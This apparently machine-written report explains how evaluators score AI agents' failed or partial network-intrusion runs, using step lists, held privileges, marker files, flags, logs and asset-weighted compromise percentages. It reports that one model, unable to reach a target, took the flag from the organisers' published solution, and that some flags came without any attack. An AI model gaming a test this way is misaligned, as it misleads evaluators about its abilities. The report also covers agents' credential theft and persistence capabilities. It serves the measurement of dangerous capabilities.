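# Scoring unfinished AI network intrusions by access gained and distance to the goal

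## Intrusion tests, unfinished runs and scoring by a list of steps

In an intrusion test, an AI agent tries to break into a computer network that evaluators have set up for the purpose. The agent is a large language model connected to a terminal and ordinary security tools. It reads the tools' output, chooses the next command, and continues without human help until it obtains what the task asked for, gives up, or runs out of budget. The practice descends from penetration testing, which *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as an authorised, simulated attack that looks for weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. When the attacker is an AI agent, evaluators also learn how much of an attack the model could carry out for a criminal, or how much of a tester's work it could take over.

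In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to retrieve a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system, often a single program or machine. More demanding tests use a cyber range, an isolated simulated network for testing attack and defence, where the agent must usually take over one machine to reach the next. A run is one attempt, which begins with the starting access and ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget. The goal is the power or data the task asks the agent to obtain.

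The simplest way to grade a run is to give it one point for reaching the goal and zero otherwise, and most benchmarks do this. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares 19 benchmarks, of which four give credit for partial progress. Pass-or-fail scoring works badly when most runs fail. Peng and colleagues point out that an agent that fails at the last step of an attack has quite different abilities from one that fails during initial reconnaissance, yet both get zero. A series of zeros is also weak evidence about the success rate, because an agent that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of failing ten runs in a row.

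Even as models improve, evaluators still have to measure how far failed runs got, because they replace the tests that models solve. For example, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a series of harder ranges that followed the first completion of one of AISI's simulated company networks, which was reported in April 2026. Evaluators usually compare a failed run with a list of expected steps. They can instead score the access the run held when it ended, what that access would have let it reach, or how much work remained before the goal.

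### Hosts, credentials, privileges and attack graphs

A host is one machine on the network, such as a server, a workstation or a router. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder log in as someone. A privilege is a specific power that the attacker has, usually on a named host. One host can offer several privileges. For example, an ordinary user account lets its holder run some programs and read some files, while full control (root or administrator rights) lets its holder do anything on that machine. For convenience, formulas also count a held credential as a privilege, since the attacker either has it or lacks it. A run's held set is all the privileges and credentials it has obtained.

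An attack graph shows which combinations of privileges let an attacker gain which further privileges. Researchers devised these graphs to help defenders learn whether an outsider could reach an important machine through unimportant ones. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) describes a full attack graph as one that shows every possible sequence of actions leading to the desired privilege, often through other hosts used as stepping stones.

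Writing out every sequence took a lot of computation. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried an earlier tool on a network of only ten hosts with five vulnerabilities each. It ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges, partly because it drew separate paths for attacks that differed only in the order of unrelated steps. Their logical attack graph leaves out that order and records only what each privilege depends on.

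An action in these graphs may depend on several things at once. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) gives an example in which one action becomes possible only after the attacker has acquired two separate privileges. A privilege may also be obtainable in several ways, any one of which is enough. In the small network that Ou and colleagues work through, an attacker who controls the web server can alter files on the file server in two different ways.

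Logical attack graphs usually also assume that the attacker keeps every privilege it obtains. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) calls this assumption reasonable in most cases, though not always applicable. It would fail, for example, if a defender closed a stolen account during a run. Where it holds, the attacker's set of privileges can only grow, so it makes sense to judge a run by the privileges the attacker held at the end.

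### A small network and three failed runs

The network in the following table is made up and is small enough to work out every score by hand. Each letter stands for something the agent can gain, and each gain takes one action. A jump host is a machine that administrators go through to reach protected servers.

| Gain | What it is | What the agent must hold first |
|---|---|---|
| a | user account on web server W | nothing |
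| b | full control of W | a |
| c | account on file server F | a |
| d | the database administrator's password | c |
| p1 to p6 | control of six workstations | c |
| e | account on jump host J | b |
| g (the goal) | control of database server D | d and e together |

Nothing else in the network depends on the six workstations. The goal requires both the password and the jump host. The password requires the file server, the jump host requires full control of the web server, and everything else requires a. A successful run must therefore gain a, b, c, d, e and g, and the shortest such run takes six actions.

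Three runs fail on this network. Run X gets into the web server, moves to the file server, and from there takes over all six workstations before its budget ends. It holds a, c and p1 to p6. Run Y holds a, b, c and d. It has the administrator's password and full control of the web server, but it never got into the jump host. Run Z holds a, b and e. It reached the jump host quickly but never touched the file server, so it has no credentials to log in to the database.

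### Three ways to count steps

A step list is a fixed, ordered list of milestones along one expected route to the goal. Someone who knows the network writes it before the runs begin. For the example network, a natural list is a, b, c, d, e, g. Evaluators compute a score from the list in one of three ways, and they do not always make clear in published results which one they used.

Steps completed is the number of listed milestones that the run achieved, regardless of their position on the list. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of 33 tasks, divides this number by the length of the list to get the progress rate. It uses generally worded milestones, such as "find the credentials" without naming a tool, because several methods may give the same result.

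A run's furthest step is the position of the last listed milestone it achieved, even if it skipped earlier ones. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks reviewed in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, grades attacks on a browser component this way, with five tiers that run from an input that reaches the faulty code to one that makes the machine run the attacker's instructions. Average results on ranges are often reported as a furthest step too. The US standards agency NIST reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, got to step 17 on average in The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network. AISI instead plots the number of steps completed on that range. Both agencies describe their ranges as sequential attack chains, and if the steps can only be completed in order, the furthest step equals the number of steps completed.

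*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a run by its unbroken sequence, which is the number of consecutive milestones the run achieved, counting from the start of the list.

The definitions are short enough to write out. Let the list be s1, s2, …, sn and let H be the held set. Then:

- steps completed = the number of positions i for which si is in H;
- furthest step = the largest i for which si is in H;
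- unbroken sequence = the largest k for which s1, s2, …, sk are all in H.

A run that has completed no steps on the list scores zero on all three measures. The unbroken sequence can never exceed the number of steps completed, which can never exceed the position of the furthest step. The three scores are equal exactly when the run skipped no steps before the furthest one it completed.

| Run | Held set | Steps completed | Furthest step | Unbroken sequence |
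|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | a, c, p1 to p6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | a, b, c, d | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | a, b, e | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Z did better than Y by furthest step, but Y did better by the other two counts, and twice as well by the unbroken sequence. Z completed 50%, 83% or 33% of the six steps, depending on the count. X made eight gains, more than Y and Z combined, but comes last on every count because the workstations are not on the list.

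The disagreement comes from the order of the list. Access to the jump host, e, is fifth on the list, but the agent needs only a and b to get it. The steps c and d come before e only because a list must put its steps in some order. On the network, the routes through the file server and the jump host are independent until they meet at the goal. The real constraints are that a comes first, g comes last, b comes before e and c comes before d. Six orders satisfy these constraints, and an expert could defend any of them.

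Suppose the expert had listed the steps as a, b, e, c, d, g. For the same runs, Y's furthest step is now 5 and its unbroken sequence 2, while Z scores 3 on both. This reverses the order of Y and Z on each measure, and X, with a furthest step of 4, has overtaken Z on that measure. This could not happen on a network that is a single chain. If every step needs the one before it, a run completes the steps in order without gaps, so all three counts agree. They differ in the example because the list puts the steps of a branching network in a single order. The example is a mild case, since all six listed steps are compulsory. Where a network offers a true alternative route to the goal, a run that takes it will miss listed steps that it never needed.

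The number of steps completed stays the same when the order changes, but it depends on how finely the expert has divided the route. If the list had split e into finding the jump host and logging in to it, and Y had never noticed that host, then Y and Z would tie at four steps out of seven. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones and scores progress by those. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer series of actions and more specialist knowledge than the early ones.

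### Lists on single-path tests: DeepRed and RangeFactory

Two evaluations from 2026 avoid most of this trouble by testing agents on systems with one path. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) introduce DeepRed, a set of ten capture-the-flag machines. They accepted only machines whose solutions had recognisable stages and a published write-up. They used each write-up to divide the machine's single solution path into yes-or-no checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering credentials, obtaining a first command line on the target or gaining full control. A run's score is the share of checkpoints the agent completed.

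Human graders at first needed several hours to decide which checkpoints a run had passed, and later just under an hour. DeepRed therefore uses two language models in turn. The first condenses the log into a summary of what the agent did, and the second compares the summary with the checkpoints and marks each as passed or failed. To test this method, four people graded 60 logs, with two people grading each log. Their agreement with each other was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best pair of models, Gemini 3 Flash for the summary and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the verdict, reached 0.72 against the human graders. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summary, agreement fell below zero whichever of four models gave the verdict, presumably because the second model could not recover evidence missing from the summary.

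Al-Kaswan and colleagues then ran ten models three times on each machine, with a limit of 60 actions per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, MiniMax-M1 came next with 22%, and Nemotron-3 Nano came last with 5%. In preliminary runs, no agent had captured the final flag on any of the ten machines. Pass-or-fail grading would have given every model a zero for those runs, whereas partial credit for checkpoints can distinguish between models.

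The 35% figure is harder to interpret. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions and tended to lose their way afterwards, and many of the checkpoints they passed were for early reconnaissance. Passing a third of the checkpoints therefore probably represents much less than a third of the difficulty. The selection also excluded models that cost more than $5 per million tokens of input or $10 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text), so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do even at the time.

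Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that a write-up may skip steps or describe only one of several workable solutions, in which case the checkpoints undercount progress made by another route. Their remedy is a separate list of checkpoints for each path. They found no such case in the runs they graded by hand, which is expected because they chose machines with a single path.

RangeFactory applies the idea to networks on a much larger scale. Jiang and colleagues built a system that attacks vulnerable services one at a time to find out what an attacker needs beforehand and what the attacker gains, then joins services that fit together into three-layer networks. They kept a network only if an agent given instructions had completed the whole attack, and 1,148 of 1,840 candidates passed. These networks cover 287 attack chains, each placed in four environments that range from about 7 to about 50 visible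 machines.

Every layer holds one vulnerable host with a hidden objective on it, and the agent can reach a deeper layer only from a foothold in the layer above. One-hop success means reaching the first objective, two-hop success the first two in order, and three-hop success all three, which completes the attack. The partial score is called chain progress. For each run it divides the unbroken sequence by the length of the chain, and it then averages over runs:

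chain progress = (1/n) × Σ (deepest hop reached in order in run i ÷ number of hops in chain i)

A run that has made two hops has also made one, so chain progress on a three-hop chain is the average of the three success rates. Kimi K3's rates were 73.8%, 64.2% and 55.7%, which average to the 64.6% that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Model | One hop (%) | All three hops (%) | Chain progress (%) | Runs that finish after a first hop (%) |
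|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 64.6 | 75.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8 | 36.2 | 46.2 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3 | 23.5 | 32.9 | 53.0 |

The last column shows that between a quarter and nearly half of the runs that broke into the first host never finished. A pass-or-fail score would have grouped these runs with those that never got in. It is not known why they stopped. The later hosts may have been harder to attack, or the agents may have lost track of a long task. Jiang and colleagues say that separating the two explanations would require runs that all begin from the same foothold, which they did not carry out.

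The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. Each model had only one run per range, and the four versions of a chain are not independent tests. Jiang and colleagues use a deliberately cautious margin of ±8 percentage points for each success rate. By the same method, the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking could be due to chance.

These figures also come from the most generous version of the task, in which the agent receives a map of the network, the names of the known vulnerabilities and any credentials it will need. Given only a starting address and an objective, Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges. Of 1,083 of its runs under those conditions, 31.2% got through one or two hosts and then failed, while 53.7% made no progress. Partial credit is most informative in conditions like these, where the large majority of runs fail and the failures are of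 two very different kinds.

When the number of surrounding machines rose from the smallest setting to the largest, Kimi K3's success rate under the generous conditions fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177. Time spent on these machines adds nothing to chain progress, just as the six workstations add nothing to X's score.

Chain progress is a sound measure here because the ranges are straight lines. Each layer can be reached only from the one before it, so steps completed, furthest step and unbroken sequence would all give the same score. RangeFactory's format could describe branching networks, but the reported experiments include none. A network like the example has no set order, so "the first two objectives in order" would depend on who wrote the list, and so would the relative places of Y and Z.

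### Tests without an expected route

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, which shows what evaluators do when a target does not fit a list of steps, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested two AI systems on three public practice machines. Two of the machines, Bob and Tr0ll, have a clear chain of attack. For each, they prepared a list of 14 steps from at least two independent walkthroughs before reading any logs. An older system running Kimi K2.5 stalled at 7 steps in its one run on Bob, and at 9 and 7 steps in its two runs on Tr0ll. A newer system running Claude Opus 4.8 solved both machines in every run.

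Lovelace and colleagues accept valid alternative routes and count a solved run as 14 out of 14 by definition. The newer system took different routes to full control of Bob, and one of its runs compressed the whole last stage into a single task. Full marks are reasonable for a run that reached the goal. But when a run fails partway along an unlisted route, the grader has to decide which listed steps its actions stand in for, because no list can specify this.

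The third machine, Metasploitable 2, has several independent weak points and no single intended chain, so Lovelace and colleagues gave it no list. This mattered little because every run solved the machine, and they could compare time and expense instead. They also tried three runs on a longer target, Enigma, again without a list, and all three failed. For those runs, they could report only that each attempted between 56 and 59 tasks and that none obtained a command line on the target.

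Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built to date, has no deliberately planted route to compromise, so its designers had no intended path to turn into a list of steps beforehand. They could write a list from the log of the first successful run, but it would describe only the route that run took. A later model that took a different route and failed close to the goal could score almost nothing on it.

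## How evaluators establish what a run reached

A score based on the held set requires a reliable record of what the agent obtained, though not an expected route. A finished run leaves only a long log of commands and tool output, so evaluators have to decide what counts as a gain and find evidence for each one. Peng and colleagues note that benchmarks with several hosts set either the theft of critical data or access to core hosts as the target. Evaluators can confirm a theft by comparing the stolen data with the original. Access is harder to confirm because logs contain many entries that look like access but aren't.

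*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) accepts only a capability that an evaluator can verify, such as an interactive command line, a remote login with valid credentials, or the ability to run commands remotely. An open connection does not count, nor does a greeting that states a service's name and version, since it gives the agent no control over the machine.

A successful login does not always prove that an agent has found a real credential. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) let agents attack a practice company network of five Windows machines. They warn the agents in the prompt that, where guest accounts exist, any user name and password will work but will only log them in as a guest. A grader who saw only that the login succeeded would record a credential that does not exist.

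### Marker files and flags

A marker file is a file with an agreed name that the agent writes on each host it takes over. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds. A marker in the temporary folder, where ordinary users can write, is evidence of user-level access, and one in the administrator's folder is evidence of full control. A checking program inspects the folders at intervals and records the host as compromised once it finds a marker. On web server W in the example network, the first marker would establish gain a and the second gain b.

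Markers take little effort to use and leave little to judgement, but they miss some access. An agent may omit the marker, and an agent that can read a host's files but not write to them cannot leave one. A marker also doesn't prove that the agent could run commands on the host, since some flaws only let an attacker write a file. Obtaining a credential leaves no marker. On a range that relied on markers, run Y's record would show a, b and c but not the database administrator's password, which is half of what the agent needed to reach the goal.

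A correct flag proves that the agent has the secret string, but not how the agent got it. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, ran six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges and reconstructed each run from its log. They treated a flag as backed by an attack only if the first genuine attack on the target came before the flag first appeared.

Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% passed this test. For another 10.9%, the model had worked out the answer in its reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of these cases, the agent could read the flag without an attack, and 17 involved memory or an outside source. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there.

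When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for flags backed by an attack, the models' scores fell by about 17 to 23 percentage points and their ranking changed. A flag alone should therefore not add control of a host to the held set, because an agent that read an exposed flag has the data but may have no privilege on the machine.

### Host logs and transcripts

Hosts also keep traces that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate break-ins, supplies read-only copies of compromised machines' disks. The agents must use the logs, configuration changes and files left by the attack to work out how the attacker got in and moved between machines. Evaluators of an attacking agent could use the same kinds of traces to check what it did. On a range, they have an advantage over real investigators because they know which machine the attacker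 started from and which logins are their own.

Logs can still be incomplete, because a machine records only the events it is set up to record and an attacker with full control can delete entries. Evaluators can protect against deletion by copying each entry, as it appears, to a machine outside the range. A copy of the disk made after the run does not show which connections were open or which programs were running.

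The agent's transcript covers the whole run, including passwords that leave no trace on any host. It is long, so evaluators often have a language model read it. Milner and colleagues used two models from different companies as judges, and had security researchers judge 92 of the cases again without seeing the models' verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had produced the flag, and with 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had.

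A keyword search of the command that first produced the flag could not replace a judge, because it marked nearly the same share of supported and unsupported recoveries as suspicious (28.2% and 29.0%). The same command can be legitimate analysis or can read an exposed flag, depending on what came before it, so a judge has to follow the order of events.

These figures are for one verdict per run, but scoring a network run takes many. If a judge were right about each gain 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a complete record of ten gains right only 35% of the time. It therefore makes sense to use markers and logs wherever they can establish whether a gain occurred, and to use the transcript only for credentials and disputed cases.

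### AgentCyberRange and its denominator

Liu and colleagues released AgentCyberRange in June 2026. One part tests attacks on web applications, and the other consists of eight ranges with 15 to 23 internal hosts each, 156 in total. Of these hosts, 43 belong to an intended attack chain and the other 113 are decoys, although the appendix describes them more loosely as decoy or supporting services. Some ranges also include antivirus software, hosts that restart during the test, or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

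In the basic setting, the agent gets only the addresses of the entry points and an instruction to compromise as many hosts as it can. The prompt adds that user-level access to more hosts usually scores better than full control of one. An attempt may last 500 steps or two hours. Liu and colleagues gave each of six models three attempts per range:

| Model | First attempt (%) | Average of three (%) | Any of three (%) | Any of three, as a share of all 156 hosts (%) |
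|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 43.9 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.8 | 12.2 | 19.5 | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1 | 11.4 | 19.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

"Any of three" counts a target if at least one of the three attempts took it, so it pools separate runs and does not show what any single run held. When the prompt included the known weaknesses and other concrete hints, GPT-5.5's score rose to 46.3% on average and 68.3% by any of three.

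The last column is converted from the published percentages, so it depends on their denominator. Liu and colleagues do not state the denominator in the main text or the appendix. However, all their first-attempt and any-of-three rates, with or without hints, correspond to whole numbers of targets out of 41. GPT-5.5's 43.9% is 18 out of 41, and its 31.7% is 13 out of 41. A denominator of 43 does not fit, since 18 out of 43 would be 41.9% and 19 would be 44.2%. The scored targets are therefore probably most of the chain hosts, with two left out for unknown reasons. The public page for the dataset, OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench*, does not confirm this, because it lists no hosts and the files are available only on request.

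GPT-5.5 took over an average of 13 hosts, which is 31.7% of the 41 targets but only 8.3% of all 156 hosts. The share of targets is a better measure of skill, because most of the other hosts have no planned weakness. An agent that took over every target and nothing else would score only 26.3% out of 156. But readers who want to know how much of the network the agent took over need the share of all hosts, and the share of targets leaves out any decoy taken over through an unplanned flaw. A report can give the number of hosts taken over along with both totals, so that readers can work out either share.

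Refusals raise a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 attempts for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues exclude these from its rates. It is unclear whether all 12 came from the 24 attempts in the basic setting or from the 72 attempts across all hint levels. If refusals counted as zero, its 15.0% average would fall to roughly 7.5% in the first case, or to about 12.5% if the refusals were spread evenly over the 72. Either figure would put it behind Qwen 3.7 Max.

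Excluding blocked tasks reverses a comparison in another benchmark. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that already have limited access to a machine can make that access last. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 86 of 203 tasks, or 42.4%, with a simple program connecting it to its tools. With OpenAI's Codex program it succeeded on 81, but Codex's safety policy blocked all three attempts at 22 tasks. Chen and colleagues drop those tasks and report 81 out of 181, or 44.8%. Out of all 203 tasks, the success rate with Codex is 39.9%, lower than with the simple program.

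Excluding refusals is reasonable if the evaluation measures what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. It still assumes that the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest, which evaluators can't check without results from those tasks. Refusals should count as failures if the evaluation measures what the system does as sold.

### Passwords found, tested and used

A password can appear in a run's output without the agent noticing it. The agent may also notice it but never try it, or use it to log in. Evaluators have to choose which of these events puts the password in the held set.

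Happe and Cito asked professional penetration testers to make such judgements. The testers could repeat an attack or try a credential on the network themselves, and the researchers checked reported accounts against the configuration file used to create the network. They counted an account as compromised if the agent had extracted its password in readable form, or had successfully used an encrypted password or login ticket instead. They recorded near misses separately as "almost-there" attacks, such as when the agent listed accounts whose descriptions contained passwords but did not recognise the passwords. They recorded promising paths that the agent wrote into its plan but never followed as a third category, "leads".

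Evaluators should count a credential once the agent has recognised it and they have confirmed that it works, without requiring the agent to use it. In run Y, the agent could neither use nor test the database administrator's password, d, without the jump host. If only used credentials counted, d could never appear in the record of a failed run on this network, because using it means reaching the goal.

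A password that appears in the transcript but that the agent didn't notice is little evidence of the agent's skill, so it should stay out of a held set that measures skill. But a criminal who reads the transcript could find it, which matters if the evaluator wants to know what a person working with the agent could do. Evaluators can allow for both uses by noting the password separately in the record.

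Happe and Cito advise rebuilding their network after every run because the agents' attacks can damage it. Rebuilding erases any password that the agent set, so testers have to confirm those passwords first. They can still confirm the network's original passwords on the rebuilt copy.

### Access gained and later lost

The usual assumption in attack graphs, that an attacker keeps every privilege it obtains, becomes less safe as ranges become more realistic. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) adds defending agents that harden the network, watch for intrusions and respond to them. An attacker on such a range can lose privileges during a run, so evaluators need to say when it held the set they report.

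Let H(t) be what the run holds after its t-th event, where an event is either a gain or a loss, and let T be the last event. Then:

- final set = H(T);
- cumulative set = everything that belongs to H(t) for at least one t;
- peak set = the H(t) with the highest score, by whatever score the evaluator uses.

Suppose a run on the example network gains a, b, c and d. A defender changes the database administrator's password, so the run loses d. The run then gets into the jump host and gains e, but the defender closes that account.

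| Record | Contents | Number of gains |
|---|---|---|
| Final set | a, b, c | 3 |
| Peak set | a, b, c, d or a, b, c, e | 4 |
| Cumulative set | a, b, c, d, e | 5 |

The cumulative set contains both d and e, which together are enough to take the goal, but the run never held both at once. The set records what the agent obtained over the whole run, not any position it was in, and reading it as a position would wrongly place the run one action from success. The peak set describes a position the run did hold, but two positions tie here, so the evaluator needs a better score than a count to choose between them. The final set describes what the defenders still have to remove.

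The type of evidence often determines whether evaluators get the cumulative, final or peak set, even if they intended to get a different one. AgentCyberRange's checker counts a host from the moment it detects a marker, so its record is cumulative. Flags also give a cumulative record, because a flag remains valid after the agent loses the host it came from. To find the final set, evaluators have to test access again at the end. To find the peak set, they need the time of every gain and loss. A timestamped log of gains and losses is therefore the best record to keep, because evaluators can work out all three sets from it later.

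### Reaching a host and keeping it

CyberPersistBench, published in September 2026, retests the agent's access after deliberately disturbing the machine. After the agent finishes, the evaluators may revoke its original credentials, restart services, stop programs or reboot the host, depending on the task. After each disturbance they issue a new random string that the agent's access must handle, so they cannot mistake an old log entry for a new success. They also check login records, or trace the running program back to the part of the operating system that started it.

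Chen and colleagues score each run by how many consecutive levels it reaches, out of six. With the simple program, GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid files for lasting access in 74.9% of the tasks and got the operating system to register them in 56.2%. The access worked in undisturbed conditions in 48.3% and survived every disturbance in 44.8%, so most failures came before the disturbances began. Overall success was lower, at 42.4%, because the evaluators also reject a result if the agent damaged the host's legitimate services.

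A further 65 tasks require lasting access on several hosts behind restricted network segments. Two of the models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each acted on at least one target host in 44 of these tasks (67.7%), so they would tie if evaluators recorded only whether an agent had acted on a target. But GLM-5.2 acted on all the targets in 22 tasks and succeeded in 18 (27.7%), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted on all of them in 15 and succeeded in 11 (16.9%).

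This is a good reason to record each host separately, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 is better at keeping access. Each model lost four tasks between acting on every target and passing the final checks. The whole gap of seven tasks between the models had already appeared when they tried to extend their access to the remaining targets. That gap could also be chance, because there were only 65 tasks and each counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

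### Starting privileges and unplanned routes

Runs start with different levels of access. AgentCyberRange's agents have to break into the entry host, while CyberPersistBench gives its agents limited access to a machine that is already compromised. Happe and Cito place their agent's machine inside the company network and supply a list of possible user names. The list is useful but is not a credential, because a name alone does not let anyone log in.

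Evaluators should record the starting set, H(0), and subtract it when counting what the agent gained. If the example range gave every run the user account on W, Y would still hold four things but would have gained only three. The supplied account should stay in the record, however, because the agent's next moves depend on everything it holds. CyberPersistBench revokes the original credentials, which shows whether the agent has built its own access or still relies on what the evaluators gave it.

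Agents also reach hosts by routes the designers did not plan, some through real weaknesses in the network and others through the test equipment. Liu and colleagues exclude markers that an agent places through the container software that runs the range, since a real company network would not offer that shortcut. They count any marker placed from within the network, whatever route the agent took to the host.

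The web part of AgentCyberRange is stricter, because an attack must hit an address on the evaluators' list as well as produce the right effect. A real flaw that is not on the list gets no credit. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, and Liu and colleagues had to confirm it by hand and report it separately from the score. *CVE-Bench v2.0* revised a benchmark of attacks on web applications because the graders had wrongly accepted some shortcuts and missed some legitimate routes. Its two main fixes lowered agents' success rates, so the old scores had been too high.

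The sensible rule for a held set is to accept gains that come from the simulated network's own weaknesses and reject those that come from the test equipment. An accepted gain may still conflict with the attack graph. Suppose an agent on the example network finds an unlisted flaw that takes it straight from its user account on W to the jump host. Its held set is a and e, which is impossible according to the graph because e requires b. The evaluator should keep the gain and add the new route to the graph, since later calculations from the old graph would overstate the work needed to reach the jump host.

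## Scoring by the hosts, credentials and privileges held

Once evaluators have a reliable record of what a run obtained, they can score it by assigning a value s(H) to the set H of hosts, credentials and privileges it holds. The score should never fall when the run gains a privilege, so s(A) ≤ s(B) whenever B contains everything in A. An attacker can ignore a privilege it has no use for, so holding more cannot leave it with fewer options. Taking over a decoy may raise an alarm, but evaluators can record that as a consequence of the action, separately from the access gained.

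Most scores in use add up weights:

s(H) = the sum of w(x) over every privilege x in H, where no weight w(x) is below zero

A plain count gives every privilege a weight of 1.

### Ranking runs without weights

One run beats another outright if it holds everything the other holds and something more. For example, Y, which holds a, b, c and d, would beat a run with only a, c and d outright. Any score that never falls when a run gains something would put Y ahead or level, so the comparison doesn't require justifying a choice of weights.

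No two of the runs X, Y and Z can be ranked this way, because only X has the workstations, only Y has the database administrator's password, and only Z has the account on the jump host. The sets of hosts, credentials and privileges that runs hold are therefore partly ordered, meaning that only some pairs of runs have a clear winner.

A single score ranks every pair of runs, even when neither run beats the other outright. The order of such a pair depends on the weights. In this example, a large enough weight on d puts Y first, one on e puts Z first, and one on the workstations puts X first. The evaluator can order the remaining two runs the same way, so the same three records can produce all six rankings. Some of these would be hard to justify, but the records alone can't rule them out. Evaluators who publish a ranking should therefore state which comparisons hold under any weights.

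### Hosts and privileges on the example network

The example network has ten hosts (W, F, J, D and the six workstations) and 12 privileges, counting the password.

| Run | Hosts held (of 10) | Privileges held (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 8 |
| Y | 2 | 4 |
| Z | 2 | 3 |

Y's two hosts, W and F, are both among X's eight, so no non-negative weighting of hosts can put Y above X. Y can at best tie, which happens if the workstations are worth nothing. Y also can't beat X on any more complicated score that depends only on hosts and never falls when a host is added.

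Yet there is a good reason to want Y ahead, since it obtained two things the goal requires that X never got: full control of W and the password. Neither appears in a list of hosts. X already had a user account on W, and the password isn't a host. If the evaluator counts b and d separately, the privileges that the runs share (a and c) cancel out, and Y ranks above X exactly when

w(b) + w(d) > w(p1) + w(p2) + … + w(p6)

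With equal weights, the score is 2 against 6, so X still scores higher. To reverse this, the password and full control of W must together outweigh all six workstations, so on average each must be worth more than three workstations.

Some evaluators count a host only if the agent has full control of it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this on two ranges that had no flags to collect. If control of a workstation means full control, X has six hosts under that rule, and Y and Z have one each. Y now gets credit for b, but X loses W and F, and the ranking is no better.

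### Network compromise percentage and asset values

Evaluators often report a share of the network instead of a count. Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, defined a weighted share called the network compromise percentage:

network compromise percentage = 100 × (total asset value of the compromised hosts) ÷ (total asset value of all hosts)

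They devised the formula for defenders. Their software worked out every host an attacker could take over in the worst case, and they compared security measures by how far each lowered the percentage. To score a run with the same formula, the evaluator limits the numerator to the hosts the run actually took over. By default, a host counts as compromised whether the attacker has a user account, has full control or can only put the machine out of service, so Y's score does not rise when it gains more access on W.

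If all hosts have the same asset value, the formula gives the share of hosts, which is 80% for X and 20% for Y and Z. Later descriptions sometimes confuse the weighted and unweighted versions. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (Enoch, Hong and colleagues, 2020) describes the measure as a percentage of hosts but calculates it from asset values. In its worked example, the attacker takes four of seven hosts, or 57%, but the reported figure is 51.23%. Each host's asset value is exactly five times its assumed attack cost, so the result is equivalent to a share of the total attack cost.

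Lippmann and colleagues recommend sorting hosts into a few classes of value, such as 100 for a desktop computer, 1,000 for a network switch and 5,000 for an important file server. A machine that others depend on gets roughly the sum of those machines' values, so a file server used by 50 desktops worth 100 each is worth 5,000.

Suppose each workstation on the example network is worth 100, the file server 600 because all six workstations depend on it, the web server and jump host 100 each, and the database server 5,000. The total is 6,400. X has taken 1,300 (20.3%), Y 700 (10.9%) and Z 200 (3.1%). The database server accounts for 78% of the total, so a run that doesn't take it cannot score above 22%.

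X's score of 1,300 counts the workstations twice, once directly and once in the value of the file server they depend on. An evaluator could avoid this by giving the file server only the value of what is stored on it.

The jump host is even harder to value. It holds nothing of interest, but administrators use it to reach the database. If the evaluator therefore gives it the same value as the database, 5,000, Z moves from last place to first. Its score rises from 3.1% to 45.1%, while X's falls to 11.5% and Y's to 6.2%.

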